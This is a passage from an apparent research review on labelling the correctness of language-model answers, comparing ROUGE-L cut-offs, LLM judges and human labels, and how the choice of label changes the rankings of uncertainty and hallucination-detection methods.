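Accuracy falls by about nine percentage points between the briefest and the most detailed answers. The main text presents this as evidence that length contributes to errors, but an appendix argues that length is not a direct cause, since step-by-step reasoning makes answers both longer and more accurate. The experiment cannot settle whether length causes errors, because a detailed answer contains more claims and so gives the judge more chances to find something wrong, even if the model answers the question itself correctly.

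The last two columns matter more for uncertainty scores. When the model is prompted for brief answers, wrong answers are more than twice as long as correct ones, so length helps identify them. When it is prompted for detail, correct and wrong answers have almost the same average length, so length no longer helps. Length may therefore be a poor guide to errors in tasks that require long answers.

The researchers also had a language model reword 1,000 TriviaQA questions to make them vaguer. Accuracy fell from 0.664 to 0.564, and the mean length of correct answers rose from 29.0 to 48.4. Adding a misleading paragraph before the question left accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.671. Unclear questions can thus lead to both longer answers and more errors, which would make length and errors correlated even if neither caused the other.

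### The choice of cut-off

Word overlap may still be a useful indicator of correctness, even though ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 produces poor labels. The same paper uses AUROC, which requires no cut-off, to measure how well several metrics separate the answers that the judge accepts from those it rejects, treating a high metric score as a sign of correctness. BERTScore compares vector representations of words, SummaC relies on an entailment model, and UniEval is a language model trained to evaluate text.

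| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.933 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

ROUGE ranks first in three of the four columns and a close second in the other. Three metrics meant to capture meaning mostly do worse. Janiak and colleagues fairly cite these results as evidence that all such metrics fall short, but the results also favour ROUGE over its usual replacements. Much of the trouble with ROUGE-L labels must then come from using a badly placed cut-off to turn a reasonably good ranking into yes-or-no labels.

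Santilli and colleagues found the same weakness with a larger set of human labels. Four annotators judged each of 450 answers, and the researchers compared these judgements with the labels from seven methods, including word overlap, embedding similarity, and LLM judges. For ROUGE-L F1 and embedding similarity, agreement with the annotators varied sharply with the cut-off. At some cut-offs used in earlier studies, agreement disappeared because nearly every answer received the same label. The best cut-off also changed with the dataset and the length of the answers, so a cut-off that works in one experiment may fail in another.

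The LLM judge and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, agreed best with the annotators. Next came ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which accepts only answers that contain all the words of the reference in order. The choice of cut-off also affected recall much less than F1. A word-overlap label can therefore come fairly close to human judgement on short factual questions if it ignores the length of the answer.

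Ilia and Aziz directly compared two cut-offs for ROUGE-L. They graded automatic labels by their F1 score against human labels, calling a label good above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L was good with a cut-off of 0.1, as were two LLM judges, but only medium with a cut-off of 0.3. Exact matching and BLEU with a cut-off of 0.6 were bad. The order of the labelling methods changed in other settings, but these grades fit the finding by Valjakka and colleagues that the best cut-offs for their answers were far below 0.3.

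Researchers have no common standard for labelling answers by word overlap. Santilli and colleagues list published ROUGE-L cut-offs ranging from 0.1 to 1.0. Later papers also disagree about which measure and cut-off Farquhar and colleagues used in their work on semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* cites them for ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3, while Santilli and colleagues cite them for SQuAD F1, another overlap measure, with the same cut-off. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, cite them for SQuAD F1 with a cut-off of 0.5.

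### How label errors change the ranking of methods

Agreement with annotators matters here mainly because the choice of labels affects which uncertainty method appears best. Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods on four datasets and four models, and found that changing only the labels changed the ranking of the methods. The ranking was more stable across the three labels closest to human judgement, which were the LLM judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall. Sequence probability, perplexity and probes (classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activations) changed rank a great deal. Answer length did well under most word-overlap and embedding labels but came last under the LLM judge's, which is consistent with a shared length bias.

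Ilia and Aziz also ranked the methods with human labels. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous, and collected answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One person labelled each answer. A second person labelled the answers in two of the twelve settings, where the kappa between the two annotators was 0.88 and 0.75. For each setting, the researchers found which of seven uncertainty methods had the highest AUROC under human labels, then looked up its average rank under good, medium and bad automatic labels.

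"Stated confidence" in the table is the confidence level the model writes when asked. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct when asked to check it. Semantic confidence is the share of other sampled answers that do not contradict the model's answer.

| Setting | Best method by human labels | Rank, good labels | Rank, medium labels | Rank, bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
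| AmbigQA ambiguous, Llama 8B | P(True) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | Semantic confidence | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Qwen 7B | P(True) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Llama 3B | Stated confidence | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 0.5B | Semantic confidence | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Qwen 0.5B | Semantic confidence | 1.5 | none | 5.2 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Llama 8B | Stated confidence | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
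| AmbigQA unambiguous, Qwen 7B | P(True) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | Stated confidence | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | Sequence probability | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Qwen 0.5B | Length-normalised probability | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Llama 3B | Length-normalised probability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Under bad labels, the best method by human labels has an average rank between fourth and sixth in nine of the twelve settings. If the labels carried no information, its expected rank among the seven methods would be 4. In six settings its average rank is worse than 5, so the labels there were worse than uninformative. For TriviaQA and Qwen 7B, they nearly reversed the order, giving predictive entropy, the worst method by human labels, an average rank of 1.3.

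The best method was a form of sequence probability in the three settings where bad labels did little damage, and another kind of method in all the others. The bad labels seem to favour probability-based scores whether or not these are the best, so the top-ranked method is correct when such a score is in fact the best. That would be a bias shared by labels and scores, although the table alone does not identify its source.

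Good labels kept the best method at an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3, but they could still change its AUROC. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels for Llama 8B on TriviaQA. Good labels lowered it by 0.11 on average and medium ones by 0.22. The ranking also varied among labels with nearly the same F1. Ilia and Aziz explain this by the kind of answer each label gets wrong, since rejecting correct answers hurts the methods that were confident about them. In their plots, ROUGE-L at 0.1 appears to penalise stated confidence more than the LLM judges do, and GPT-5.4-mini as a judge may penalise sequence probability more than ROUGE-L does.

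They conclude that researchers should check a label inside the experiment where they plan to use it, by comparing its ranking with the ranking from human labels on a small sample, because general agreement with people is not enough. Their samples were small, with 100 answers per setting. The method ranked best under human labels can only keep its place or fall under other labels, so singling it out explains part of its decline, but that effect alone could not push its average rank past 4.

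Researchers who are free to choose the label can also make a particular method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three, first using a reference result averaged over several LLM judges, then using whichever label and settings favoured that method most.

| Method | Top three, reference labels | Top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
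| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| G-NLL, based on the probability of one answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. Some gain is inevitable because the most favourable of several noisy results is usually partly luck. But the gains are large enough that researchers can make their method look much stronger through a labelling choice that few readers would question. They could also do this by accident, if they try several labels and keep the one whose results look most sensible.

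LLM judges reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, the measured performance of an uncertainty method had a standard deviation of up to 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges roughly halved it. A standard deviation of 0.04 is nearly as large as the 0.051 gap between the top two methods for Mistral on NQ-Open. Agreement between judges also depends on the questions. Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4.1 and found kappas from 0.85 to 0.94 on their three question sets but only 0.71 on TruthfulQA, which they then dropped from the study.

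### Current practice and the case for word matching

Ilia and Aziz surveyed the labels used in 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. The papers were published between 2020 and March 2026 and came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Some papers used more than one kind of label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Source of the correctness labels | Papers | Share |
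|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 26 | 39% |
| Word overlap | 19 | 28% |
| Exact or fuzzy matching | 14 | 21% |
| Semantic similarity | 11 | 16% |
| Not identifiable | 7 | 10% |
| Human annotators | 6 | 9% |

Of the 61 papers with automatic labels, only 14 checked them against human judgement. LLM judges are now the most common choice, but word-overlap labels remain widespread. About 60% of the papers reported AUROC, so the distortions above could affect much of this literature.

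Some recent work has switched to LLM judges because of these findings. *CHORD* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting hallucinations, rejects ROUGE-L labels as noisy and uses an LLM judge instead. The switch doesn't settle how to count refusals. *CHORD* groups them with correct answers, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* groups them with wrong ones. With examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. Its accuracy was 29% with refusals counted as wrong and would be about 48% with them counted as correct. An uncertainty method that scores refusals as highly uncertain would look good if refusals count as wrong and bad if they count as correct.

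Lamb and colleagues argue for keeping word matching because an LLM judge adds cost and delay, and matching works well for short answers. They consider a single criterion too unreliable, so they use three in sequence. Their procedure accepts an answer that contains a reference word for word, then tries approximate string matching, and finally accepts any remaining answer whose SQuAD F1 is above 0.5. They also convert number words to digits and accept a full date when the reference gives only the year, two cases in which simple matching rejects correct answers.

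Their prompts contain four or ten examples to keep the answers brief, which removes much of the length problem before the labelling starts. The first step is close to ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, the overlap label that agreed best with Santilli and colleagues' annotators. The near-equal accuracies for Llama with examples also suggest that word matching can be adequate under these conditions. It can still mislabel answers that mention the reference only to deny it, or that offer several candidates.

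Both the defence and the criticism of word-overlap labels therefore rest on brief answers to questions with one short reference, and the error rates and cut-offs apply only indirectly to long text. Santilli et al. and Lamb et al. chose question answering because correctness is easier to define there than in tasks such as summarisation, and Ilia and Aziz leave long answers to future work. A biography has no two-word reference to check for, and it can get six claims right and two wrong. ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1 would reject any biography that did not reproduce the whole reference text, and a cut-off of 0.1 that suits one-word references has no particular meaning for references of 200 words.

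## Word overlap and human judgement on long answers and summaries

Researchers first used ROUGE for a different job, ranking summarisation programs, and on longer texts than the answers in these datasets. In the early 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a regular comparison of such programs. Assessors compared each program's summaries with ones people had written. According to *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), even a simple evaluation of this kind would take more than 3,000 hours, so the field needed an automatic score that ranked the programs in roughly the same order as the assessors did.

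The assessors judged coverage by going through a human summary one sentence or clause at a time and estimating how much of its content the program's summary expressed. A false sentence lowered the score only by taking up room that the program could have used for something in the human summary. Word overlap is a natural substitute for this judgement because two summaries that cover the same events tend to share names and numbers.

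The rules of the contest also removed problems that arise when overlap serves as a label in question answering. Summaries had a set length, often 100 words, so a program could not gain or lose much by writing more. DUC's version of ROUGE-L counted only recall. Each document had up to four human summaries, and ROUGE took the best match among them. Lin then averaged each program's ROUGE scores over all its summaries, did the same with its coverage scores, and computed the correlation between the two averages across programs. The figures for ROUGE-L were:

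| Task and year | Programs | Summaries judged per program | Correlation, one reference | Correlation, several references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| One document, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, about 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
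| Several documents, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

ROUGE-L correlated very closely with human coverage scores for summaries of one document, but only moderately for 100-word summaries of several. Lin suspects that the human averages for the latter were unstable because they were based on so few summaries. That can't be the whole explanation, since the correlations were 0.81 and 0.82 for the 200-word and 400-word summaries of 2001, which also numbered only 29 per program. These results come from programs more than twenty years old, and neither ROUGE-L nor the human coverage scores measure whether a summary is true.

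### Averages over many texts and verdicts on one

A metric's errors on single texts can cancel out in a system's average, and a simple model shows how many texts that takes. Suppose a text's overlap score is the quality of the system that wrote it plus noise. Suppose also that the noise is independent from one text to the next, and that its standard deviation is $r$ times the standard deviation of quality across systems. The correlation between quality and a system's average score over $n$ texts is then

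$$\rho_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/n}}.$$

If $r$ is 5, the correlation is 0.20 for a single text, 0.74 for an average over 30 texts, 0.93 over 149 and 0.96 over 295. Labelling one answer as correct or incorrect is the single-text case ($n = 1$), so a correlation of 0.9 between system averages doesn't show that the metric can label individual answers.

Much of the noise arises because people can summarize the same text in many ways. Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004) cites work by van Halteren and Teufel, who collected 50 human summaries of a single text and found that any two chosen at random were very different. They concluded that one reference was not enough to evaluate a summary. The assessors also added noise. When they rated the same pair of texts more than once, their ratings matched about 82% of the time for single-document summaries and 92% for multi-document summaries.

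ROUGE-L can rank two sentences correctly and still accept the wrong one, as an example that Lin uses in its favour shows. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, so ROUGE-L ranks the better sentence first. But a cut-off of 0.3 would accept both, although the second reverses who killed whom.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from text to text. If a system always words things differently from the references, its average score stays too low however many texts it writes. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers have validated automatic metrics, describes such a case. Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that people preferred summaries by GPT-3, while scores based on references were inversely correlated with those preferences. The review also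 cites a 2017 study by Novikova and colleagues, in which word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to separate middling ones from good ones. Word overlap therefore becomes less reliable, even for ranking systems, as the systems improve.

### Faithfulness of single summaries

Researchers nevertheless used ROUGE as a general measure of summary quality. Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, cites a survey of the main computational linguistics conferences of 2021, in which every paper that introduced a new summarisation model used ROUGE and 69% used only ROUGE. Reiter also describes a student whose summaries had good ROUGE scores despite many invented details.

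In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four systems summarise 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset, in which the reference for each article is the single sentence that introduces it. Three annotators checked each summary and each reference, marking any words that the article did not support. In a second task, annotators used outside sources such as Wikipedia to decide whether the summaries with unsupported words were true anyway.

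The table gives each metric's rank correlation with these judgements at the level of individual texts. The entailment score is the probability an entailment model assigns to the article implying the summary. The question-answering score measures whether questions generated from the summary have the same answers in the article as in the summary.

| Metric | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factual truth |
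|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

In the same study, ROUGE-L looks much better when scores are averaged for each system. A summary counts as "faithful" here unless all three annotators marked the same word as unsupported.

| Source of the summaries | ROUGE-L | Faithful | Faithful or true |
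|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 31.27 | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| TConvS2S | 25.80 | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 24.65 | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| PtGen | 23.76 | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| Journalists (the references) | – | 23.1% | – |

Across the four systems' averages, ROUGE-L has a correlation of 0.67 with the share of faithful summaries and 0.94 with the share that are faithful or true. Four systems is a very small sample, and both correlations depend mostly on BertS2S, which leads in every column. Among the other three, PtGen has the lowest ROUGE-L but the most faithful summaries. Choosing the system with the highest ROUGE-L would have picked the best one, but using ROUGE-L to find the unfaithful summaries would have worked little better than chance.

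Part of the failure comes from the references themselves. About 77% of them contain something that the article does not support (last row of the table), because journalists add background they know from elsewhere. A system that reproduced every reference exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score and still be unfaithful to the article about three times out of four. Word overlap also missed plain inventions. A summary of an article about the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith and his candidacy for mayor of London called him "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour candidacy. It scored 0.36 on ROUGE-L.

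Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment score to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S, but lowered ROUGE-L from 31.27 to 28.87, so selecting for ROUGE would have worked against faithfulness here. They warn that entailment is easy to exploit, because an article entails any sentence copied from it. Entailment also does not always work as well as it did on their data. *FEQA* (2020) compared metrics with human ratings of faithfulness on two news datasets and found no significant correlation for its entailment metric in most cases.

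In later work that Reiter describes, Moramarco and colleagues had doctors correct computer-written summaries of medical consultations and recorded how long the corrections took. The number of single-character edits needed to turn a summary into a reference note had a correlation of 0.55 with correction time, and all seven versions of ROUGE did worse. Even the edit count fell short of 0.7, which Reiter considers the minimum for a useful metric.

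### Whether newer metrics agree with people

ROUGE's weakness on single texts does not mean that its replacements work. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, studied six kinds of hallucination metric on four datasets, with 37 language models and five decoding methods (ways of choosing each next word). They compared the metrics with existing labels only on responses that two of the datasets had already published, not on output from the 37 models. For BEGIN, human annotators checked dialogue replies by four older systems against a source text. HaluEval pairs correct responses with false ones generated by ChatGPT, so its labels mostly record how the responses were made.

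The metrics in this comparison work as follows:

- Critic is an entailment-type classifier trained on dialogue.
- The LLM judge is GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls GPT-4.
- UniEval here scores factual consistency.
- Knowledge-BERTScore is BERTScore between the response and the source.
- Q² generates questions from the response and checks whether the source gives the same answers.
- The ensemble combines the other five.

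The paper's main table uses different measures for different metrics, but an appendix gives a weighted F1 score for all of them. This score is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses, weighted by how common each type is. The last row below shows the score for labelling every response hallucinated.

| Metric | BEGIN, CMU | BEGIN, TopicalChat | BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions |
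|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Every response "hallucinated" | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The LLM judge is the only metric that stays above 0.6 on all five sets. Critic does well on BEGIN, whose dialogues resemble its training data, but drops to 0.49 and 0.53 on HaluEval. Q² scores 0.87 on HaluEval's questions and 0.40 on the CMU dialogues.

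Some of the high scores are misleading. More than 80% of the responses in the first two columns are hallucinated, and UniEval, Knowledge-BERTScore and the ensemble labelled nearly all the responses there as hallucinated. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a "mirage" of success. It also affects their preferred metric, the judge, whose score of 0.71 on TopicalChat is lower than the 0.74 obtained by labelling every response as hallucinated.

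The comparison leaves out ROUGE-L and BLEU, so it cannot show how well word overlap agrees with annotators. Kulkarni and colleagues computed ROUGE-L for the 37 models on their other two datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, and tested whether scores differed between base and instruction-tuned models, between model sizes, and between decoding methods. ROUGE-L and the LLM judge both differed significantly in all six tests. Kulkarni and colleagues report a consistent effect of model size only for the judge, but their published p-values also show one for ROUGE-L and three other metrics. These results suggest that word overlap can detect differences between groups of models, which is close to its original use. They are not evidence that ROUGE-L ranked the models correctly, because the tests used no human labels.

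### A small human check on longer answers

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, compared correctness labels on short and longer outputs. Their paper is mainly about probes trained on a model's internal activations. To check the labels, one author read pairs of outputs, with the prompt and the reference for each but not the automatic scores, and decided which output was better or that neither was. The author continued until each of three datasets had 50 pairs with a clear preference.

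Somers' D measures agreement between the metric and the person. It is the number of pairs that the metric orders as the person did, minus the number it orders the other way, divided by the total of 50 pairs. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | SciQ | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in words | 1.5 | 2.3 | 20.9 |
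| Pairs viewed to find 50 preferences | 261 | 109 | 91 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 [0.72, 0.96] | 0.92 [0.82, 1.00] | 0.48 [0.24, 0.72] |
| AlignScore | 0.84 [0.68, 0.96] | 0.84 [0.68, 0.96] | 0.32 [0.04, 0.56] |
| LLM judge (GPT-5) | 0.80 [0.68, 0.90] | 0.94 [0.86, 1.00] | 0.52 [0.30, 0.74] |
| Exact match | 0.44 [0.30, 0.58] | 0.76 [0.64, 0.88] | 0.00 [0.00, 0.00] |

ROUGE-L, AlignScore and the judge all agree closely with the annotator on the two short-answer sets, but much less closely on XSum. ROUGE-L's D of 0.48 on XSum means that it ordered 74% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, compared with 76% for the judge and 66% for AlignScore. The intervals are too wide to say which of the three is best on XSum.

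ROUGE-L's good result on short answers is compatible with the many labelling errors that Janiak and colleagues found. Somers' D, like AUROC, needs no cut-off. The test was also easier than labelling every answer, because it left out pairs without a clear preference, 81% of those viewed for SciQ. Stacey and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check. Their "long" outputs were single-sentence summaries, so it did not cover answers of several paragraphs.

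Another experiment in the paper shows how much the choice of label can matter for longer answers. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on the judge's labels, then evaluated them with three kinds of label using the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much the average correctness of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It is 1 if the answers are discarded in the best possible order, 0 if the order is random and negative if it is worse than random. The longer answers came from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions whose answers average 37 words.

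| Label used for evaluation | Short answers | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| AlignScore | 0.66 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | −0.35 |

On short answers, the probe appears to work under all three labels. On PubMedQA, the same uncertainty scores look good under the judge's labels and worse than random under ROUGE-L. The labels sometimes agree more closely, as when a probe trained on AlignScore labels scored between 0.36 and 0.40 on PubMedQA under all three.

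Answer length may again be responsible. Some of the model's answers to PubMedQA were a bare "yes" or "no", and Stacey and colleagues note that these had low AlignScores. Against a 37-word reference, a one-word answer cannot score above 2/38, or 0.05, on ROUGE-L. If the judge accepts a correct "yes", a probe trained on the judge's labels will treat such answers as reliable, while ROUGE-L will rank them as the worst in the set. The paper does not test this explanation. The human check did not include PubMedQA, so we cannot tell from it which label is more accurate. The probe's 0.69 may partly reflect errors it learned from the judge.

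### Where word overlap does follow human judgement

The case for word overlap is strongest when there are few correct ways to word a text. Oliva and colleagues conclude that word-based metrics suit short factual texts and outputs that have to match the reference closely. Program code is one example, though the kind of overlap measured still matters. In a study by Liguori and colleagues that the review cites, exact match and edit distance agreed best with human ratings of generated code, while ROUGE-4 and BLEU-4, which look for shared runs of four words, did not capture whether the code was correct.

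Word overlap can also be a better guide to the faithfulness of a summary when the summary is compared with its source rather than with a reference summary. *FFCI* (2020), using the data of Maynez and colleagues, reproduced the low correlation between faithfulness and ROUGE-1 against the reference, at 0.199. The correlation rose to 0.361, not far below that of entailment, when *FFCI* compared each summary with the source sentences that matched it best. *FEQA* likewise found that overlap with the source tracked faithfulness better than overlap with the reference on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay close to the wording of the articles. On XSum, where summaries are reworded more freely, overlap with the reference had no significant correlation with faithfulness. Reusing the source's words leaves fewer chances to introduce something new, although a summary can still combine those words into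 a false statement.

Better references help as well. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2024 study of news summaries by Zhang and colleagues, in which replacing the original references with ones by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness. Unsupported statements in many of the original references would explain this. The number of references had a smaller effect on ROUGE-L. In Lin's 2003 data on summaries of several documents, using four references instead of one raised its correlation with coverage only from 0.50 to 0.53. The correlation for ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words, rose from 0.54 to 0.76. Longer runs rarely match a single reference, so ROUGE-3 benefits more from additional references.

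Which words a metric counts can matter more than the number of references. In the 2001 data for 100-word summaries of several documents, ROUGE-1 with one reference correlated with coverage at 0.48. The correlation rose to 0.86 after Lin removed common words such as "the" and "of". Two 100-word texts share many of these words whatever their topics, and those matches obscure the matches between content words.

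However, no version of ROUGE is best everywhere. Oliva and colleagues describe one study of news summaries in which ROUGE-4 agreed best with human judgement and ROUGE-1 worst, and another, on different data, in which ROUGE-1 agreed best. They also report that LLM judges usually agree with people better than older metrics do, but the correlations remain low to moderate and vary a good deal.

An open-ended biography meets few of the conditions under which word overlap works well. The model writes from memory, so there is no source text to compare the biography with, and the model can choose both its facts and its wording. Using several references would make a true claim more likely to match one of them. But if no reference mentioned Ilse Marrant's orchids, the true sentence about the orchids would still lower the biography's precision, just as an invented sentence of the same length would.

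## Word overlap between repeated answers as a sign of agreement

Word overlap can also serve as an uncertainty score, which compares a model's answers only with one another and needs no reference. The standard version is the lexical similarity baseline of Kuhn and colleagues with its sign reversed, so that a higher value means more uncertainty. For $N$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to one prompt, it is

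$$U = -\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{ROUGE-L}(y_i, y_j).$$

The score is −1 if all the answers are identical and 0 if no two of them share a word. Some studies use BLEU instead of ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-L can score two contradictory answers as more similar than two that agree. Suppose a model is asked three times when Ilse Marrant took over the Antwerp garden, and it answers "She became director in 1957", "Her time as director began in 1957" and "She became director in 1952". The first two answers are true. They have five and seven words and share three, "director in 1957", so their ROUGE-L is 6/12, or 0.50. The false third answer shares four of its five words with the first, for 0.80, and only "director in" with the second, for 0.33. The mean of the three scores is 0.54, so the uncertainty score is −0.54.

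Two more sets of answers show the problem more clearly. In one, "The garden came under her direction in 1957" replaces the false answer, so all three agree. In the other, the three answers all begin "She became director in" but end with 1952, 1957 and 1961. The last column gives semantic entropy, computed from the share of answers in each group.

| Three answers | Mean ROUGE-L | Lexical uncertainty | Entropy over meanings |
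|---|---|---|---|
| One year in three wordings | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Two wordings of 1957, and 1952 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0.64 |
| One wording with three years | 0.80 | −0.80 | 1.10 |

The lexical score ranks the three sets in the reverse of the correct order. It treats paraphrases as a sign of uncertainty and misses a contradiction between answers that share a sentence pattern. However, these examples are worst cases, and real answers may not vary this way.

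### When changed words mean changed facts

The score works well if a model words its answers consistently. Suppose it always answers in the same sentence of $w$ words, one of which carries the fact, and let $q$ be the probability that two sampled answers have the same word in that place. Their ROUGE-L is 1 if they agree and $1 - 1/w$ if they don't, so the expected score is

$$U = -\left(1 - \frac{1-q}{w}\right).$$

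Among questions with answers of the same length, mean word overlap ranks the questions by how often the model's answers disagree, as a perfect comparison of meanings would. For one-word answers, the mean overlap is $q$, the probability that two answers agree.

A changed fact affects the score less in a longer text, as it does when ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference. If repeated answers disagree completely about a one-word fact, the score changes by $1/w$, where $w$ is the number of words in each answer. That is 0.2 for a five-word answer and 0.005 for a 200-word text.

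Word overlap also needs no second language model, so it adds no errors from one, and it runs the same way on texts of any length. Entailment models are mostly trained on pairs of single sentences, which are very different from texts of several paragraphs. They are also slower. With 20 sampled answers there are 190 pairs, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports that comparing them with an entailment model took more than a second per question.

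Word overlap can also supplement a comparison of meanings. Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, have a model answer a question, then block that answer and measure how persistently the model returns to it. They identify a return by the highest of three similarity scores, two from vector representations of meaning and one from the longest common subsequence. The longest common subsequence catches spellings such as "NorthCarolina", which a model may produce when it can no longer write "North Carolina". They label the answers used to train their detector by ROUGE-L against a reference, with a cut-off of 0.3, so the detector may learn some of the errors in those labels.

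### Human labels on GPT-3 biographies

In an early test on long text, *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used a different kind of word count. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages, averaging 185 tokens, about 238 subjects, nearly all of them people. They then sampled 20 more passages from each prompt and scored each sentence of the original by how well the samples agreed with it.

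Annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly false and 40% entirely false. Two people labelled 201 of these sentences, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75 for true against false and 0.60 for all three labels. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label. A passage's score is the average over its sentences, counting 0 for an accurate sentence, 0.5 for a partly false one and 1 for an entirely false one.

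Manakul and colleagues compared five ways of measuring agreement:

- The unigram variant counts how often each word occurs in the samples and the passage together, and scores a sentence by its rarest word.
- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample and averages those similarities.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and counts how often a sample leads to a different answer.
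- The entailment variant averages the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompt variant asks ChatGPT whether each sample supports the sentence, and averages the answers.

The unigram score is the negative logarithm of a word's relative frequency. Eleven biographies of 33 words each contain 363 words. A word that occurs only once in all of them scores ln 363, or 5.9, and a word that occurs once in every biography scores ln 33, or 3.5. An invented birthplace that appears in one sample out of many therefore scores high, but so does an unusual synonym.

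The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding sentences of each kind. Random guessing scores the share of such sentences in the data, and a perfect method scores 1. "Hard cases" are entirely false sentences in passages that GPT-3 did not wholly invent. The last column gives the correlation between a method's passage scores and the annotators'. The two rows under the chance row use GPT-3's own token probabilities, without any samples.

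| Method | False sentences | Hard cases | True sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 | – |
| Average token probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Least likely token | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.505 | 0.578 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
| Unigram | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
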